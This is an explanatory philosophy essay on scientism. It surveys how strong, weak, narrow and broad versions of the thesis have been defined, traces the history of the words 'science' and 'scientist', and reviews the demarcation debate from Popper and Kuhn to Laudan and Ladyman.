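# Scientism and the Definition of Science: Is All Rational Inquiry Scientific?

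## What does scientism claim, and who holds it?

Scientism is the view that science is the only source of knowledge, or at least the best one. It matters mostly because it would demote other apparent sources of knowledge. If science is the only source, then whatever people think they know from history, philosophy, religion or everyday observation either belongs to science in some extended sense or isn't knowledge. If science is merely the best source, those other kinds of knowledge still count but rank below it. Few philosophers accept the label for themselves, but many more accuse others of scientism, and much of the literature concerns what exactly the accused believe. How much scientism excludes depends largely on how broadly "science" is defined and, less obviously, on what counts as knowledge.

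### Knowledge, evidence and the a priori

Philosophers usually start by assuming that knowledge is more than true belief. Someone who correctly guesses the winner of a race has a true belief, but does not know who will win. The guesser lacks justification, which is a good reason for the belief or a reliable way of arriving at it. People normally justify a factual belief by having enough evidence, which is anything that bears on whether a claim is true, such as a fingerprint, a thermometer reading or a witness's report.

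A claim is empirical if we need experience of the world to find out whether it is true, as with the boiling point of lead. It is a priori if we can settle it by thinking alone. In *Scientism with a Humane Face*, James Ladyman (2018) gives the example of a person who has never come across a fox but knows that a vixen is a female fox. That looks like a fact about words, and an empiricist (someone who holds that knowledge of the world comes from experience) can accept it. Mathematics is a harder case, as Ladyman admits, because pure reasoning there seems to yield substantive knowledge.

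Writers on scientism tend to use "knowledge" more loosely than this. Hietanen, Turunen and colleagues, in *How Not to Criticise Scientism* (2020), use the word for any valuable end product of inquiry, and they think the vagueness does no harm for their purposes. Moti Mizrahi, in *What's so bad about Scientism?* (2017), uses it for the final products of inquiry that academic disciplines publish in articles and books, and he sets perception and introspection aside as more basic sources. A woman who looks in her coat pocket and finds her keys knows, in the ordinary sense, where they are, so anyone who says that science is the only source of knowledge has to account for her case. Her case doesn't count against scientism on Mizrahi's usage, because looking in pockets is not an academic discipline.

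### A reproach and a thesis

The economist Friedrich Hayek probably did much to spread the English word "scientism". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientism*, he used it in 1942 for a fascination with the tools of natural science that led people to imitate its techniques and vocabulary in fields where they might not fit. He worried that social scientists would end up with only the physicist's tools. Later critics broadened the charge. The philosopher Tom Sorell defined scientism as "putting too high a value on science" compared with other branches of learning, and Susan Haack defined it as "an exaggerated kind of deference towards science".

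These definitions make scientism wrong from the outset, because nobody can defend putting *too high* a value on something or deferring to it more than it deserves. Mizrahi makes three complaints about them. First, they build disapproval into what looks like an honest account of a word's meaning, much as if one defined abortion as murder. Second, they beg the question against anyone inclined to hold the view, since they assume the mistake that the critic ought to demonstrate. Third, they turn the dispute into one about words, because a supporter could just as well define scientism as giving science the *proper* amount of value, and the two sides would then be talking past each other.

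For these reasons Mikael Stenmark, Rik Peels and Mizrahi treat scientism as a thesis that could be true or false. Stenmark and Peels oppose scientism, so the neutral usage is not limited to its defenders. According to Mizrahi in *For and Against Scientism*, Peels prefers this usage because he thinks whether a strongly pro-scientific attitude is reasonable should itself be up for debate. In *Scientism Schmientism!*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2020) notes that the pejorative usage leads us to ask whether anyone in modern society fits the description, while the neutral one leads us to ask whether the view is defensible.

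A critic can accept the neutral definition and still think the view is dreadful. Massimo Pigliucci, who edited a book on the subject with Boudry, does so in *No Matter How You Put It, Scientism Is Still A Bad Idea* (Blog of the APA, 2020). He asks whether science is the only or best source of knowledge, and says that anyone who answers yes has "an epistemic disease". The insult is as strong as Haack's, but a supporter could accept his statement of the view. Turunen, Hirvonen and Pättiniemi point out in *Epistemological scientism and the scientific meta-method* (2023) that the logical empiricists, a group of philosophers centred on Vienna between the wars, endorsed scientism under its German name. More recently, Alex Rosenberg, Don Ross and Ladyman have proudly adopted the word.

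Vrahimis (2023), in *Algorithmic Opinion Mining and the History of Philosophy*, observes that the neutral classification leaves out one legitimate critical use of the word, for applying scientific methods where they do not apply. Examples would be running an experiment to find out whether all triangles have three sides, or gathering data on a question that nobody has properly formulated. Ladyman would call such cases bad science, or pseudoscience when the trappings of science are only for show, and would keep "scientism" for something else. This disagreement seems to be mostly about labels. Vrahimis's more important point is that the criticism is compatible with the thesis, since somebody could believe that all knowledge comes from science and also that scientists sometimes misapply their methods. Showing that a particular study of, say, poetry is foolish therefore doesn't refute scientism.

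Even as a neutral thesis, scientism comes in several kinds. The one at issue here is epistemological scientism, which concerns where knowledge comes from. Methodological scientism is the claim that scientific methods are better than the methods of other fields, or are the only ones that work. Metaphysical scientism is the claim that what exists is what exists according to science. People often hold these views together, but a person can hold one without the others. Ladyman, for example, defends a form of scientism while arguing that physics has refuted materialism, the doctrine that everything is matter.

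### Four versions of the claim

Hietanen and colleagues, a group of Finnish philosophers, divide epistemological scientism into four positions using two distinctions. The first, which they take from Mizrahi, is between strong scientism, which holds that science is the only source of knowledge, and weak scientism, which holds that it is the best. The second is between a narrow definition of "science", which covers only the natural sciences, and a broad one, which also includes some or all of the human sciences, as the German *Wissenschaft* does.

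| | Narrow definition of science | Broad definition of science |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Only the natural sciences give knowledge. | Only the sciences give knowledge, and these include at least some social sciences or humanities. |
| Weak | The natural sciences are the best source of knowledge. | The sciences are the best source of knowledge, and these include at least some social sciences or humanities. |

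Rosenberg, an American philosopher of science, holds the narrow and strong version. In 2011 he called scientific methods "the only reliable ways to secure knowledge of anything". His view is narrow because he also holds that we must accept physics as the whole truth about reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concludes that there is no free will and no difference between right and wrong, and that history, biography and literature are confusions that stem from the brain's evolved taste for narrative.

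Critics have mostly aimed at this version, but Hietanen and colleagues know of no clear supporter besides Rosenberg, and Boudry also thinks barely anyone else believes it. The group finds so few supporters partly because it discounts popular books, where it thinks authors may exaggerate to sell copies. That caution is reasonable, but the group doesn't apply it very evenly. Rosenberg and Jerry Coyne both wrote their books for general readers, yet Hietanen and colleagues count Rosenberg as a supporter of this version and quote Coyne in support of another.

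The example cited for the narrow and weak position is the chemist Peter Atkins, who in 1995 called science "the best procedure yet discovered for exposing fundamental truths about the world". His position counts as weak because he calls science the best procedure, not the only one. The evidence that it is narrow is thinner, and rests on his naming the elucidation and control of *nature* as the goals of science. Other writers cite Atkins's work of the same year for a different claim, that science can in principle answer every question. The two claims are compatible, because how far science reaches is a separate matter from how it ranks against its rivals. Of these, the grid records only the ranking.

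The broad and strong position has more distinguished supporters. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine told an interviewer in the 1990s that he accepted scientism in the sense that "science is our only route to knowledge and truth". The claim is less drastic coming from him than it would be from Rosenberg, because Quine counted psychology, economics, sociology, history and philosophy itself among the sciences, and thought that scientists differ from laymen chiefly in being more careful. The psychologist B. F. Skinner also held the position ("It is science or nothing"), as does the evolutionary biologist Coyne. In Why Evolution Is True's *Boudry on scientism and “ways of knowing”* (2020), Coyne defines science broadly as any profession that relies on hypotheses, tests and confirmation to understand the world, including plumbing and car mechanics. "Broad" therefore has at least two meanings, one limited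 to the academic disciplines and another that includes any careful factual inquiry, and some of the later arguments work against only one of them.

Boudry represents the broad and weak position in the grid. Hietanen and colleagues quote a 2017 chapter in which he says that any answerable factual question can be answered by "methods that are at least continuous with science". He did not call himself a supporter of scientism at the time and doubted that the term was useful.

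### Disputed placements

Boudry may not belong in the cell where he is placed. In the 2020 essay he offers a definition of scientism that he would endorse: "there are no other ways of knowing apart from those used by the sciences". He counts history and the humanities as sciences, so the view is broad. But "no other ways" means that only the methods of the sciences give knowledge, which on a plain reading puts him with Quine and Coyne. He already leaned that way in the chapter, where he claimed that every answerable question can be answered by methods continuous with science, without adding that other, inferior methods would also work.

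Mizrahi's place on the narrow–broad axis is disputed. Hietanen and colleagues class him with Atkins as narrow and weak, because he argues that the natural sciences and medicine outperform the arts and humanities. Mizrahi, with some reason, describes his own conception as "weak and broad". His 2017 paper counts the social sciences as scientific when it compares disciplines, and Hietanen and colleagues' own rule is that accepting some of the human sciences is enough to make a view broad. But he leaves out the humanities, including philosophy, and when Turunen and colleagues restate the grid in 2023, they explain "broad" by a *Wissenschaft* that includes the humanities. By that wording he falls somewhere in between. The disagreement is small, but it shows that the line between narrow and broad could be drawn in several places, and that the group behind the grid has not always drawn it in the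 same place.

"Best" is ambiguous as well. Turunen and colleagues illustrate weak scientism with the weather: anyone can know that it is raining by looking out of the window, but scientific research gives a better grasp of the conditions. The 2020 paper spells out the demanding claim behind this example, that science is the best form of inquiry for *every* form of knowledge. Mizrahi proposes a test that is easier to pass, which is to sample scientific and non-scientific knowledge claims and see whether most of the scientific ones are better. Science could do well on that test and still do worse than another discipline on a particular subject, or be unable to address the subject at all.

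Ladyman told Hietanen and colleagues that he was not inclined to agree with any of their four versions of scientism. They had classed him and Ross as holding the broad, strong version because the two had jointly stated that no institutional filter other than science works reliably. He described his own version as narrow and weaker than weak: natural science can study anything that can be studied at all, though it may not offer the best methods for doing so. This claim is about what science can study, which the grid leaves out. Weak scientism in its demanding form implies Ladyman's claim, because science cannot be the best way to study something that it cannot study. But his claim does not imply weak scientism, since a person could think that neuroscientists are able to investigate the enjoyment of music and that a good critic will nonetheless tell us more about it.

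In his 2018 chapter, Ladyman rejects the strong thesis that all knowledge comes from science, which he finds implausible because we also have memory, perception and testimony. He recommends thinking of scientism as a stance, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's term for an orientation made up of commitments and values as well as beliefs. For Ladyman, its core is that no domain is off limits to science in principle, and that common sense, intuition and religious tradition are open to revision when scientific findings contradict them. On this view, a folk remedy's long history is no defence if it fails in trials.

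In the same chapter, though, Ladyman calls experience-based science the best way to learn about the world. That is close to a standard statement of weak scientism, and it is hard to reconcile with "weaker than weak". Perhaps he means that science is best overall but not for every target. The two remarks would then be consistent, and his view would be closer to Mizrahi's than either the grid or his own description suggests.

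### Too narrow or too broad

An example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows what all these people disagree about. A parent knows that her toddler likes to be tickled. No natural scientist established this, so if Rosenberg's version of scientism is read literally, either she doesn't know it or his version is false. Most people will find it easier to believe that his version is false. Historians' knowledge of the past raises the same problem on a larger scale.

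Coyne can count what the parent did as science, broadly construed. She tried tickling, the child laughed, and she tried again with the same result, which meets his definition because she tested a hypothesis. But a defender who deals with every counterexample this way will seem to be calling any inquiry science once it has succeeded, and then it is hard to see what the thesis denies. Hietanen and colleagues reject this complaint, but they report that critics such as Peels restrict "science" to the natural sciences because scientism would otherwise exclude practically nothing. If "science" only means reasonable thinking, scientism may be true but trivial.

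The claim that science is the best source of knowledge, rather than the only one, allows that the parent has knowledge, but its defenders must still define science. As Turunen and colleagues argue, nobody can hold that science is superior to other ways of finding things out unless they can tell them apart. The definition must therefore be broad enough that what the parent and the historian know still counts as knowledge, but narrow enough to exclude some serious claimant to knowledge.

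## What has the word "science" meant?

The English word "science" came from the Latin *scientia*, by way of French, in the Middle Ages. People have since used it for very different sets of subjects, and medieval scholars generally thought theology a better example of a science than the study of animals. A definition of scientism can therefore use any of several meanings of "science", and the choice affects which kinds of knowledge the thesis excludes.

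### From certainty to testing

Most Latin authors, including Cicero, used *scientia* loosely for understanding or any body of knowledge. Philosophers often wanted a stricter sense. *Recasting the “Scientism” Debate* (Gottlieb, 2019) traces that sense to Aristotle's *Posterior Analytics*, which describes what organised knowledge would ideally look like.

Thomas Aquinas, commenting on Aristotle in the thirteenth century, held that a person with *scientia* of something "knows that it is impossible for it to be otherwise". Such a person deduces further truths from self-evident principles, as a geometer does.

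Mathematics met this standard best, and Robert Grosseteste, another medieval commentator, thought that nothing else was *scientia* in the strictest sense. The study of living things fell well short because its truths seemed to hold only for the most part. Dogs have four legs, for example, but a particular dog may have three. Theology usually qualified, although a minority worried that its first principles were articles of faith.

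In the fourteenth century, William of Ockham and Jean Buridan pointed out that merely probable knowledge, gained from experience, was useful too, but philosophers were slow to call it science. John Locke, writing in the seventeenth century when experiment was already popular, suspected that natural philosophy (roughly our physics and chemistry) was "not capable of being made into a science". He was more hopeful about ethics, because he believed people could deduce some moral truths. Thomas Hobbes recognised only two sciences, geometry and politics. As late as 1765, the French *Encyclopédie* defined science as "clear and certain knowledge".

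By then many people were using the word more freely. Samuel Johnson's dictionary gave five senses, including "any art or species of knowledge", and a character in *Pride and Prejudice* (1813) calls dancing a science. The usage narrowed to something like the present one only after the middle of the nineteenth century. By the 1860s English speakers used the word mainly for "physical" and "experimental" investigations. Chemistry and physics were the models, and mathematics was still included.

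Gottlieb explains the shift as a change in what people considered the best theoretical knowledge, from the kind that could not be wrong to the kind they had tested most rigorously. This accounts well for the rise of physics and biology, but it doesn't fully explain why the range of subjects called science also shrank. History was excluded even though historians also check their claims against evidence.

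Some Victorians objected to this narrowing of the word. John Ruskin told an Oxford audience in 1872 that chemists and mathematicians had a "ridiculous notion" that their sphere was peculiarly scientific, and he counted ethics, history, grammar, music and painting as sciences too. Ten years later, the critic Matthew Arnold argued that "all learning is scientific which is systematically laid out" and traced to its original sources. The narrower usage prevailed, though Arnold at least had a reasonable case.

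### The first "scientists"

William Whewell, a Cambridge polymath and philosopher of science, first put the word "scientist" into print in March 1834, in an unsigned review of Mary Somerville's *On the Connexion of the Physical Sciences*. According to Making Science Public's *Science communication* (2016), he was complaining in that passage that the sciences were drifting apart, so that English lacked even a name for "students of the knowledge of the material world collectively". He did not coin the word for Somerville, though people still sometimes say he did.

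Members of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had felt the same lack at their meetings. *Inventing the Scientist* (Snyder, 2011) describes how the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge, as a "real metaphysician", forbade them to call themselves philosophers, and how Whewell then proposed "scientist" by analogy with "artist". The review also mentions the suggestion "nature-poker", which was presumably not very serious, according to the University of Kent's *Whewell and the coining of ‘scientist’ in the Quarterly Review*.

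Many of the people we now call scientists disliked the new word "scientist". Kelvin and Faraday opposed it, and Darwin never used it. In 1894, according to The Conversation's *How man of science was dumped in favour of scientist*, a magazine editor asked eight prominent writers and men of science whether the word was legitimate, and five of the seven who replied said no. The biologist Thomas Huxley thought it "about as pleasing a word as 'Electrocution'". Americans had adopted it by the 1870s, which made the British more suspicious of it. When the journal *Nature* canvassed opinion in 1924, it found more support, but the zoologist E. Ray Lankester still feared that any "Barney Bunkum" could claim such a vague title. The British came to accept the word after the Second World War.

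Some of this resistance was probably snobbery. But Richard Gregory, the editor of *Nature*, kept his staff from using the word because he thought research had become so specialised that nobody cultivated science in general any more. If he was right, "science" is a collective name for many separate studies. Defenders of scientism treat these studies as a single source of knowledge, so they need to say what the studies have in common.

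### Wissenschaft and Hansson's definition

German speakers use *Wissenschaft* for all the academic disciplines. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson contrasts this with English, in which political economy and sociology count as sciences but history and the study of literature usually do not. He thinks the German word is better suited to the study of pseudoscience, because Holocaust deniers misrepresent history much as creationists misrepresent biology.

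Hansson (2024), in *Scientific Expertise is Needed to Identify Pseudoscience*, restates a definition he first published in 2013: a science, such as biology or chemistry, is "the totality of knowledge and knowledge-creating activities" that supplies "the currently most reliable information within its subject-area".

The opening words cover both research and its results. The physicist Hohenberg (2010), in *What is Science?*, prefers to separate the two, using "science" for what scientists do and "Science" for the body of public, consistent knowledge that eventually emerges from it, with arithmetic as the clearest example. He places philosophy, medicine and technology outside both, though he grants that medicine contains a lot of science. Hansson's wording seems more useful for the dispute over scientism, because a source of knowledge is more naturally an activity than a body of results.

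The word "currently" in the definition makes a claim's scientific status depend on when it is made. Someone who claimed in the late eighteenth century that Newton's laws of motion hold at all speeds was not promoting pseudoscience, but someone who knows about relativity and claims this today probably is. This is also why the definition names no method. In a reply to a critic, Hansson observes that scientists have changed even how they test hypotheses, for instance by adopting randomisation and blinding, so any fixed list of methods would eventually go out of date.

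"Most reliable" is a comparison, so it doesn't alone set a minimum level of reliability. Physicians around 1800 used many treatments that we now know to be dangerous and useless, but their discipline could have been the best available source on disease. Counting such a discipline as a science seems acceptable, provided nobody infers from the label that its information is good.

Hansson excludes from science any subject-area that academics do not study systematically. Conjurers have the best knowledge of conjuring, and much the same is true of football, chess and violin playing. A claim about violin technique can be as badly wrong as one about molecules, but it isn't pseudoscience, because violin playing is not a science. Telepathy would fall within the domain of science if it existed, so Hansson can call the claim that it exists pseudoscientific.

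Ordinary English also leaves out art history, but Hansson recommends that philosophers use "science" broadly enough to include it. He gives three reasons: the English boundary is a historical accident with no sensible justification, the disciplines on either side of it increasingly depend on each other, and the category that deserves philosophical attention consists of the fact-finding practices that produce the most reliable information in their areas. The last reason applies more widely than he wants, since conjurers also appear to have such a practice. If a university opened a department of conjuring, the subject might become a science by his rule even if conjurers had learned nothing new.

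Hansson's broad sense is narrower than Coyne's, which counts plumbing and car mechanics as science. Hansson classes a mechanic's search for a fault, journalism and criminal investigation as fact-finding practices outside science. In *How Connected Are the Major Forms of Irrationality?*, he says that these practices use largely the same patterns of reasoning as science. Strong scientism is therefore false under his definition, because conjurers and mechanics know things without doing science. Weak scientism is easier to defend, though partly because his definition already describes science as "most reliable".

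### Science as an honorific

Gottlieb draws the bolder conclusion from this history that people have generally used "science" and its ancestors for whatever they took to be the best sort of theoretical knowledge at the time, rather than for a particular subject or set of methods. The word therefore praises as well as describes. On this view, physics and biology are model sciences today because of their rigour, not their subject matter. If so, it is hard to see why any topic open to theoretical knowledge should lie permanently beyond science.

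Gottlieb's main target is Leon Wieseltier, a former literary editor of the *New Republic*, who argued that the sciences cannot capture the inner life and should leave the human world to the humanities. Gottlieb contrasts him with the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who also thinks that today's physical sciences leave out subjective experience but allows that a future science might include it. Gottlieb thinks Wieseltier treats the current methods of science as if they defined it permanently. There are real obstacles, such as the ethical limits on experimenting on people, or the years of conversation with parrots needed to replicate Irene Pepperberg's work on their linguistic abilities. Gottlieb regards these as practical difficulties that somebody might one day overcome.

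This is a good reply to anyone who infers a permanent limit from the failures of current neuroscience. It is weaker against a critic who names the methods, for example by saying that we will never learn what grief is like through measurement and controlled experiment. Gottlieb can answer that a future science might use other methods, but the critic made no claim about those, so calling them scientific would not refute her.

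Locke's remark about physics was right in one sense, because physicists still cannot demonstrate their laws from self-evident principles. People have since stopped requiring this of a science. A reader who had concluded from Locke that experiment would never yield anything very valuable would have been badly wrong, which supports Gottlieb's warning. But Locke's actual claim was about certainty, and the later success of physics under the name "science" doesn't count against it.

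The historical generalisation also has exceptions. Johnson's definition covers "any art or species of knowledge", not only the best theory, and Darcy's dancing isn't theory at all. Historians have the best theoretical knowledge there is of many past events, yet most English speakers today don't call them scientists. Hansson's description of ordinary usage as partly descriptive and partly normative fits these cases better. Calling something a science usually praises it as a contribution to knowledge, but convention largely determines which subjects qualify.

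### An institution or a family

Pigliucci emphasises the institutions more. On the Blog of the APA he calls science a "time-dependent cultural construct", which now includes granting agencies, university faculty, Ph.D. programmes, textbooks and peer review. By this definition, he says, Galileo wasn't doing science, though he was doing something that resembled it and led to it. Modern historians and philosophers aren't really doing science either, even if they borrow some of its tools.

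He also calls science a family-resemblance concept, an idea he takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein's example was the word "game". Many games have a winner, but solitaire need not have one, and no list of features fits all games and nothing else. People learn the word from examples and use it without a sharp boundary. In *The Demarcation Problem*, Pigliucci follows the philosopher John Dupré in treating science the same way, and compares it with the concept of a biological species, which also covers very different cases.

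Pigliucci places fields on two scales, one for empirical support and one for theoretical understanding. Particle physics and evolutionary biology score high on both. Superstring physics has sophisticated theory but so far no new evidence to support it, while many social sciences have plenty of evidence and incomplete theory. Astrology and intelligent design score low on both. He suggests that fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of membership in a category, could make the scheme rigorous if someone found a way to measure the two quantities.

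The institutional account and the family-resemblance account fit together poorly. On the family-resemblance account, a science can presumably lack peer review, just as a game can lack a winner, and Galileo's measurements and mathematics would give him a strong claim to be a scientist. Pigliucci accepts in the earlier chapter that Galileo and Newton were doing science, and places them at the point where physics was passing from "protoscience" to maturity. That seems the more sensible verdict, because the institutional definition, though useful for studying how research works now, makes Galileo's status depend on arrangements that did not exist in his lifetime rather than on how he investigated falling bodies.

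### Reporting, stipulating and improving

Some of these disagreements arise because people are giving different kinds of definition. A dictionary definition describes how speakers use a word, and it can be wrong. Pigliucci appeals to usage when he says that most people don't use "science" for plumbing or for finding one's way around the New York subway. He is surely right about modern English, but the same claim would be inaccurate for German or for English in 1800.

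In a stipulative definition, a writer states what they will mean by a word. Hohenberg's capital-S "Science" is largely stipulative. Nobody can refute a stipulation by citing ordinary usage, although readers may find it inconvenient. The danger is that readers may mistake a conclusion that holds in the stipulated sense for one about science as everybody else understands it. Someone who stipulates that all knowledge from evidence is science can truthfully say that science is our only source of empirical knowledge, but has not shown that physicists know more about the past than historians do.

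Hansson instead proposes that philosophers change how they use the word, keeping enough of its familiar meaning for it to be recognisable, because the revised category groups things more usefully. His proposal can be criticised on its merits, as the conjuring example shows, but not merely because English speakers don't talk that way, which he already knows. Pigliucci asks what could justify expanding the word, apart from an ideological wish to colonise other fields. Hansson's three reasons are at least an attempt at an answer. Kidd, in *Doing Away With Scientism*, worries that defenders of scientism who count history and philosophy as science broaden their claim so much that it no longer says anything specific. That objection concerns the broad definition's effect on scientism, and it could be correct even if the definition is good for other purposes.

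The history of usage shows that the broad sense of "science" is not a recent invention by supporters of scientism, since Arnold, who opposed scientism, was defending a broad sense in 1882. It also helps us read older authors, because somebody who didn't know what Locke meant by "science" would take him for a sceptic about physics. But we cannot learn from it whether a historian's conclusions about the causes of a war are as reliable as a chemist's about a reaction. Oxford's painters would have known no more about the world if the university had taken Ruskin's advice and classed them as scientists. To compare the historian with the chemist, we have to look at how each gathers evidence and reasons from it, and whether the chemist has a method that the historian lacks.

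## Is there a scientific method that sets science apart?

Many nineteenth-century thinkers believed that all the sciences share one method, and that this method makes them trustworthy. René Descartes had proposed such a method in 1637, but he expected it to deliver certainty. By the middle of the nineteenth century most philosophers had given up on certainty. As Larry Laudan argues in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983), they could no longer separate science from mere opinion, because a fallible theory is a kind of opinion too. The French philosopher Auguste Comte, the physicist Ernst Mach and others turned to method to tell the two apart. Scientists could make mistakes, they thought, but their method was the best way to test claims about the world and would eventually expose those mistakes.

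In the 1890s the English statistician Karl Pearson argued that the unity of science lies wholly in its method and not in its subject matter. Anyone who classifies facts, sees how they are related and describes the order in which they occur is doing science, whether the facts concern human history, the populations of cities or the digestive organs of a worm. Pearson excluded metaphysics because metaphysicians each build their own system, whereas people who apply the scientific method to the same facts should reach nearly the same conclusions.

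According to Laudan, supporters of this idea had to show that the various sciences use the same methods and that these methods work better than others. They never established the first point, because they couldn't agree on what the method was. John Herschel and John Stuart Mill thought it consisted of rules for generalising from observations. Others wanted theories to mention only observable things. William Whewell, who coined the word "scientist", and the American philosopher Charles Peirce judged a theory by whether it successfully predicted something surprising. Some popular rules, such as the advice to prefer simple theories, were so vague that nobody could tell whether a scientist had followed them.

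### Popper and risky predictions

The demarcation problem is the problem of saying what separates science from other activities. Karl Popper (1962), who gave the problem its name, argues in the lecture *Science* that an appeal to observation could not solve it. Astrologers had a huge collection of observations in horoscopes and biographies. In Vienna in 1919, Popper worked with the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper once described to him a case that did not seem to fit the theory. Adler explained it easily, although he had never seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to that experience.

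Popper gives the example of two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save it. Adler could explain that the first man needed to prove to himself that he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Freud's followers could also explain both men, the first by repression and the second by sublimation. If a theory fits whatever people do, we learn very little from finding that it fits a particular case.

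Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that the sun bends light, so stars close to the sun in the sky should appear shifted slightly away from it. The sun's glare normally hides these stars, but Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed them during an eclipse in 1919, and astronomers could compare the pictures with photographs of the same stars taken at night. If there had been no shift, the observations would have refuted the theory. The size of the shift mattered too, because on one older view of light, classical physics already predicted about half the effect.

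Popper therefore proposed that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that it conflicts with some observation we could conceivably make. He did not mean that scientific theories are true or that all others are worthless. He thought Freud and Adler had noticed important things, which psychologists might one day put into testable form. He also thought a theory could lose its scientific status. In his view, some of Marx's predictions were testable and failed, and Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree.

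The discovery of Neptune is harder for Popper to handle. In the nineteenth century, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *Philosophy of Science* (2026) recounts, Newton's theory gave the wrong positions for Uranus. Astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was disturbing the orbit, and found Neptune. Popper can fairly reply that the extra planet was a testable guess, unlike the Marxists' reinterpretations. But astronomers later made the same kind of testable guess about Mercury, whose orbit also disagreed with Newton's theory, and the planet they proposed, Vulcan, does not exist. They could not have used falsifiability to tell in advance which of the two failures counted against Newton.

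The criterion also admits too much. A palm reader who predicts that a client will have two children by the age of 30 has made a falsifiable claim.

### Kuhn, Feyerabend and Laudan

Thomas Kuhn, in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, objected that Popper had described all of science in terms that apply only to its occasional revolutions. Most research is what Kuhn called normal science, in which researchers take the basic theory for granted and use it to solve puzzles. If someone fails to solve one, colleagues usually blame that person rather than the theory, much as we blame the player when a chess problem goes unsolved. Researchers begin to doubt the basic theory only in a crisis, for example after the best people in the field have failed repeatedly.

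Kuhn agreed that astrology is not a science, but he thought Popper had given the wrong reason. Popper accused astrologers of making their predictions too vague to fail. Kuhn replied that the historical record contains many astrological predictions that plainly failed, and that astrologers admitted as much. They also had respectable explanations, since few people knew the exact moment of their birth and the tables of planetary positions were poor. Doctors and weather forecasters still explain their failures in similar ways. But astrologers had no useful way to respond to a failure. An astronomer whose prediction went wrong could check the old observations, make new ones or adjust the model, and each of these tasks led to further puzzles. An astrologer faced so many possible sources of error, most of them beyond his control, that he could learn almost nothing from any particular mistake.

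Kuhn's account of astrology is better than Popper's, but puzzle-solving is less convincing as a general test of science, and Kuhn himself warned against looking for a sharp one. People who compose and solve chess problems have skill, a tradition and agreed standards for a solution, but they don't learn much about the world by doing so. A supporter of scientism needs a feature of science that helps explain why scientists know more than other people. Puzzle-solving within an accepted framework helps explain this only if the framework is good to begin with.

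Paul Feyerabend attacked fixed rules of method in his 1975 book *Against Method*. He argued from history that scientists have at some time broken every rule that philosophers have proposed, and that science was often better for it. His main example was Galileo, who defended the motion of the Earth when much of the accepted evidence seemed to count against it, and who relied on a telescope that nobody could yet explain properly. Feyerabend offered the slogan "anything goes" as the most informative rule available to a philosopher who insists on one without exceptions, not as advice to scientists. But rules with exceptions can still be good rules, and a scientist who usually avoids patching up a failing theory is probably right.

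Laudan was more concerned that falsifiability admits too much. Flat-Earthers, creationists, water diviners and hunters of the Loch Ness monster all count as scientific, provided they can name some observation that would change their minds. Any refuted theory also qualifies, since its refutation proves that it was testable. Laudan had two objections to the defense that testability comes in degrees and that physics has more of it than astrology. First, the only worked-out theory of degrees of testability, Popper's, can compare two theories only when one logically implies the other, and relativity does not imply astrology. Second, even if we could make the comparison, a highly testable theory may have failed all its tests, so its testability is no reason to believe it.

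Laudan wanted a criterion that classifies the obvious cases as we do and is precise enough to classify the others. It must also show that scientific claims have better support than unscientific ones, or it would have no philosophical interest. Its conditions must be necessary and sufficient, because with only a necessary condition we could say that astrology is not a science but never that physics is one. None of the proposals he considered meets these requirements. If sciences are fields with well-tested claims, then carpenters, who know that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint, have a better claim to be scientists than many cosmologists. If a science must make progress, then acoustics may not have been a science between 1750 and 1780.

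He concluded that no such criterion exists, because the activities we call sciences differ too much in how well supported they are. He thought philosophers should drop the question and the word "pseudo-science", and ask instead what makes any belief well founded.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*, Laudan's paper led to a series of replies and eventually to renewed interest in the demarcation problem. One reply came from Pigliucci, whose family-resemblance account doesn't require necessary and sufficient conditions. Laudan's demand for them was probably too strict, since we use plenty of concepts that lack them. His point about the variety among sciences is harder to answer. If some sciences are well supported and others are speculative, "science is the best source of knowledge" can be true at most on average, and we can't infer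 from an average that a particular claim in cosmology is better supported than a particular claim in carpentry.

In 2019 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes reported, in a passage that Turunen and colleagues quote, broad agreement among scholars who study science that "there is no (singular) scientific method". Scientists work in communities, she wrote, and make decisions for both empirical and social reasons, using diverse methods. Those methods could still have something in common, but if she is right, nobody can define science as whatever people discover by *the* scientific method.

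### Why scientism needs a boundary

Most scientists can ignore this debate. A geologist, for example, can date a rock without defining science. But supporters of scientism rank science above other kinds of inquiry, so they need some way to distinguish it from them. Ladyman thinks it unreasonable to demand a full account of scientific method from these supporters, but he agrees that they must have something to say about it.

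We can see without a definition of science that physics has a far better record than astrology. But Turunen and colleagues argue that a comparison of clear cases supports a conclusion only about clear cases, unless we also know why the successful ones succeed. Some physicists consider string theory a physical theory in excellent standing, while others think it uncomfortably close to pseudoscience, and the achievements of chemistry don't show which side is right. First impressions are not reliable either, since experts at first ridiculed both Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift and Ignaz Semmelweis's explanation of childbed fever. This argument seems right because the dispute over scientism is mostly about unclear cases, such as whether philosophy and literary criticism rank below science.

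Turunen and colleagues examine several ways a supporter might draw the boundary without relying on a single method. The obvious one is to list all the proper scientific methods and say that anyone who uses none of them is not doing science. But a critic will ask what criterion we use to choose the methods. The list would also have to stay open, since methods change, as Hansson pointed out, and we can't use an open list to tell whether an unfamiliar method belongs on it. If we have a good criterion for adding methods, we can use that instead of the list.

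Another option is to define science by its institutions. Ladyman and Ross wrote in 2007 that science is "demarcated from non-science solely by institutional norms", and they identified genuine science partly by its funding from serious foundations and agencies. This has some appeal, since the large research councils do seem to fund a lot of good work, but it requires a way to tell which agencies are serious. If they are the ones that fund genuine science, the definition is circular, and a wealthy creationist foundation could declare itself serious in the same way. Ladyman and Ross could avoid this by judging agencies on the later success of the research they fund. But they would then need a standard of successful research, and that standard would distinguish science from non-science instead of the institutions.

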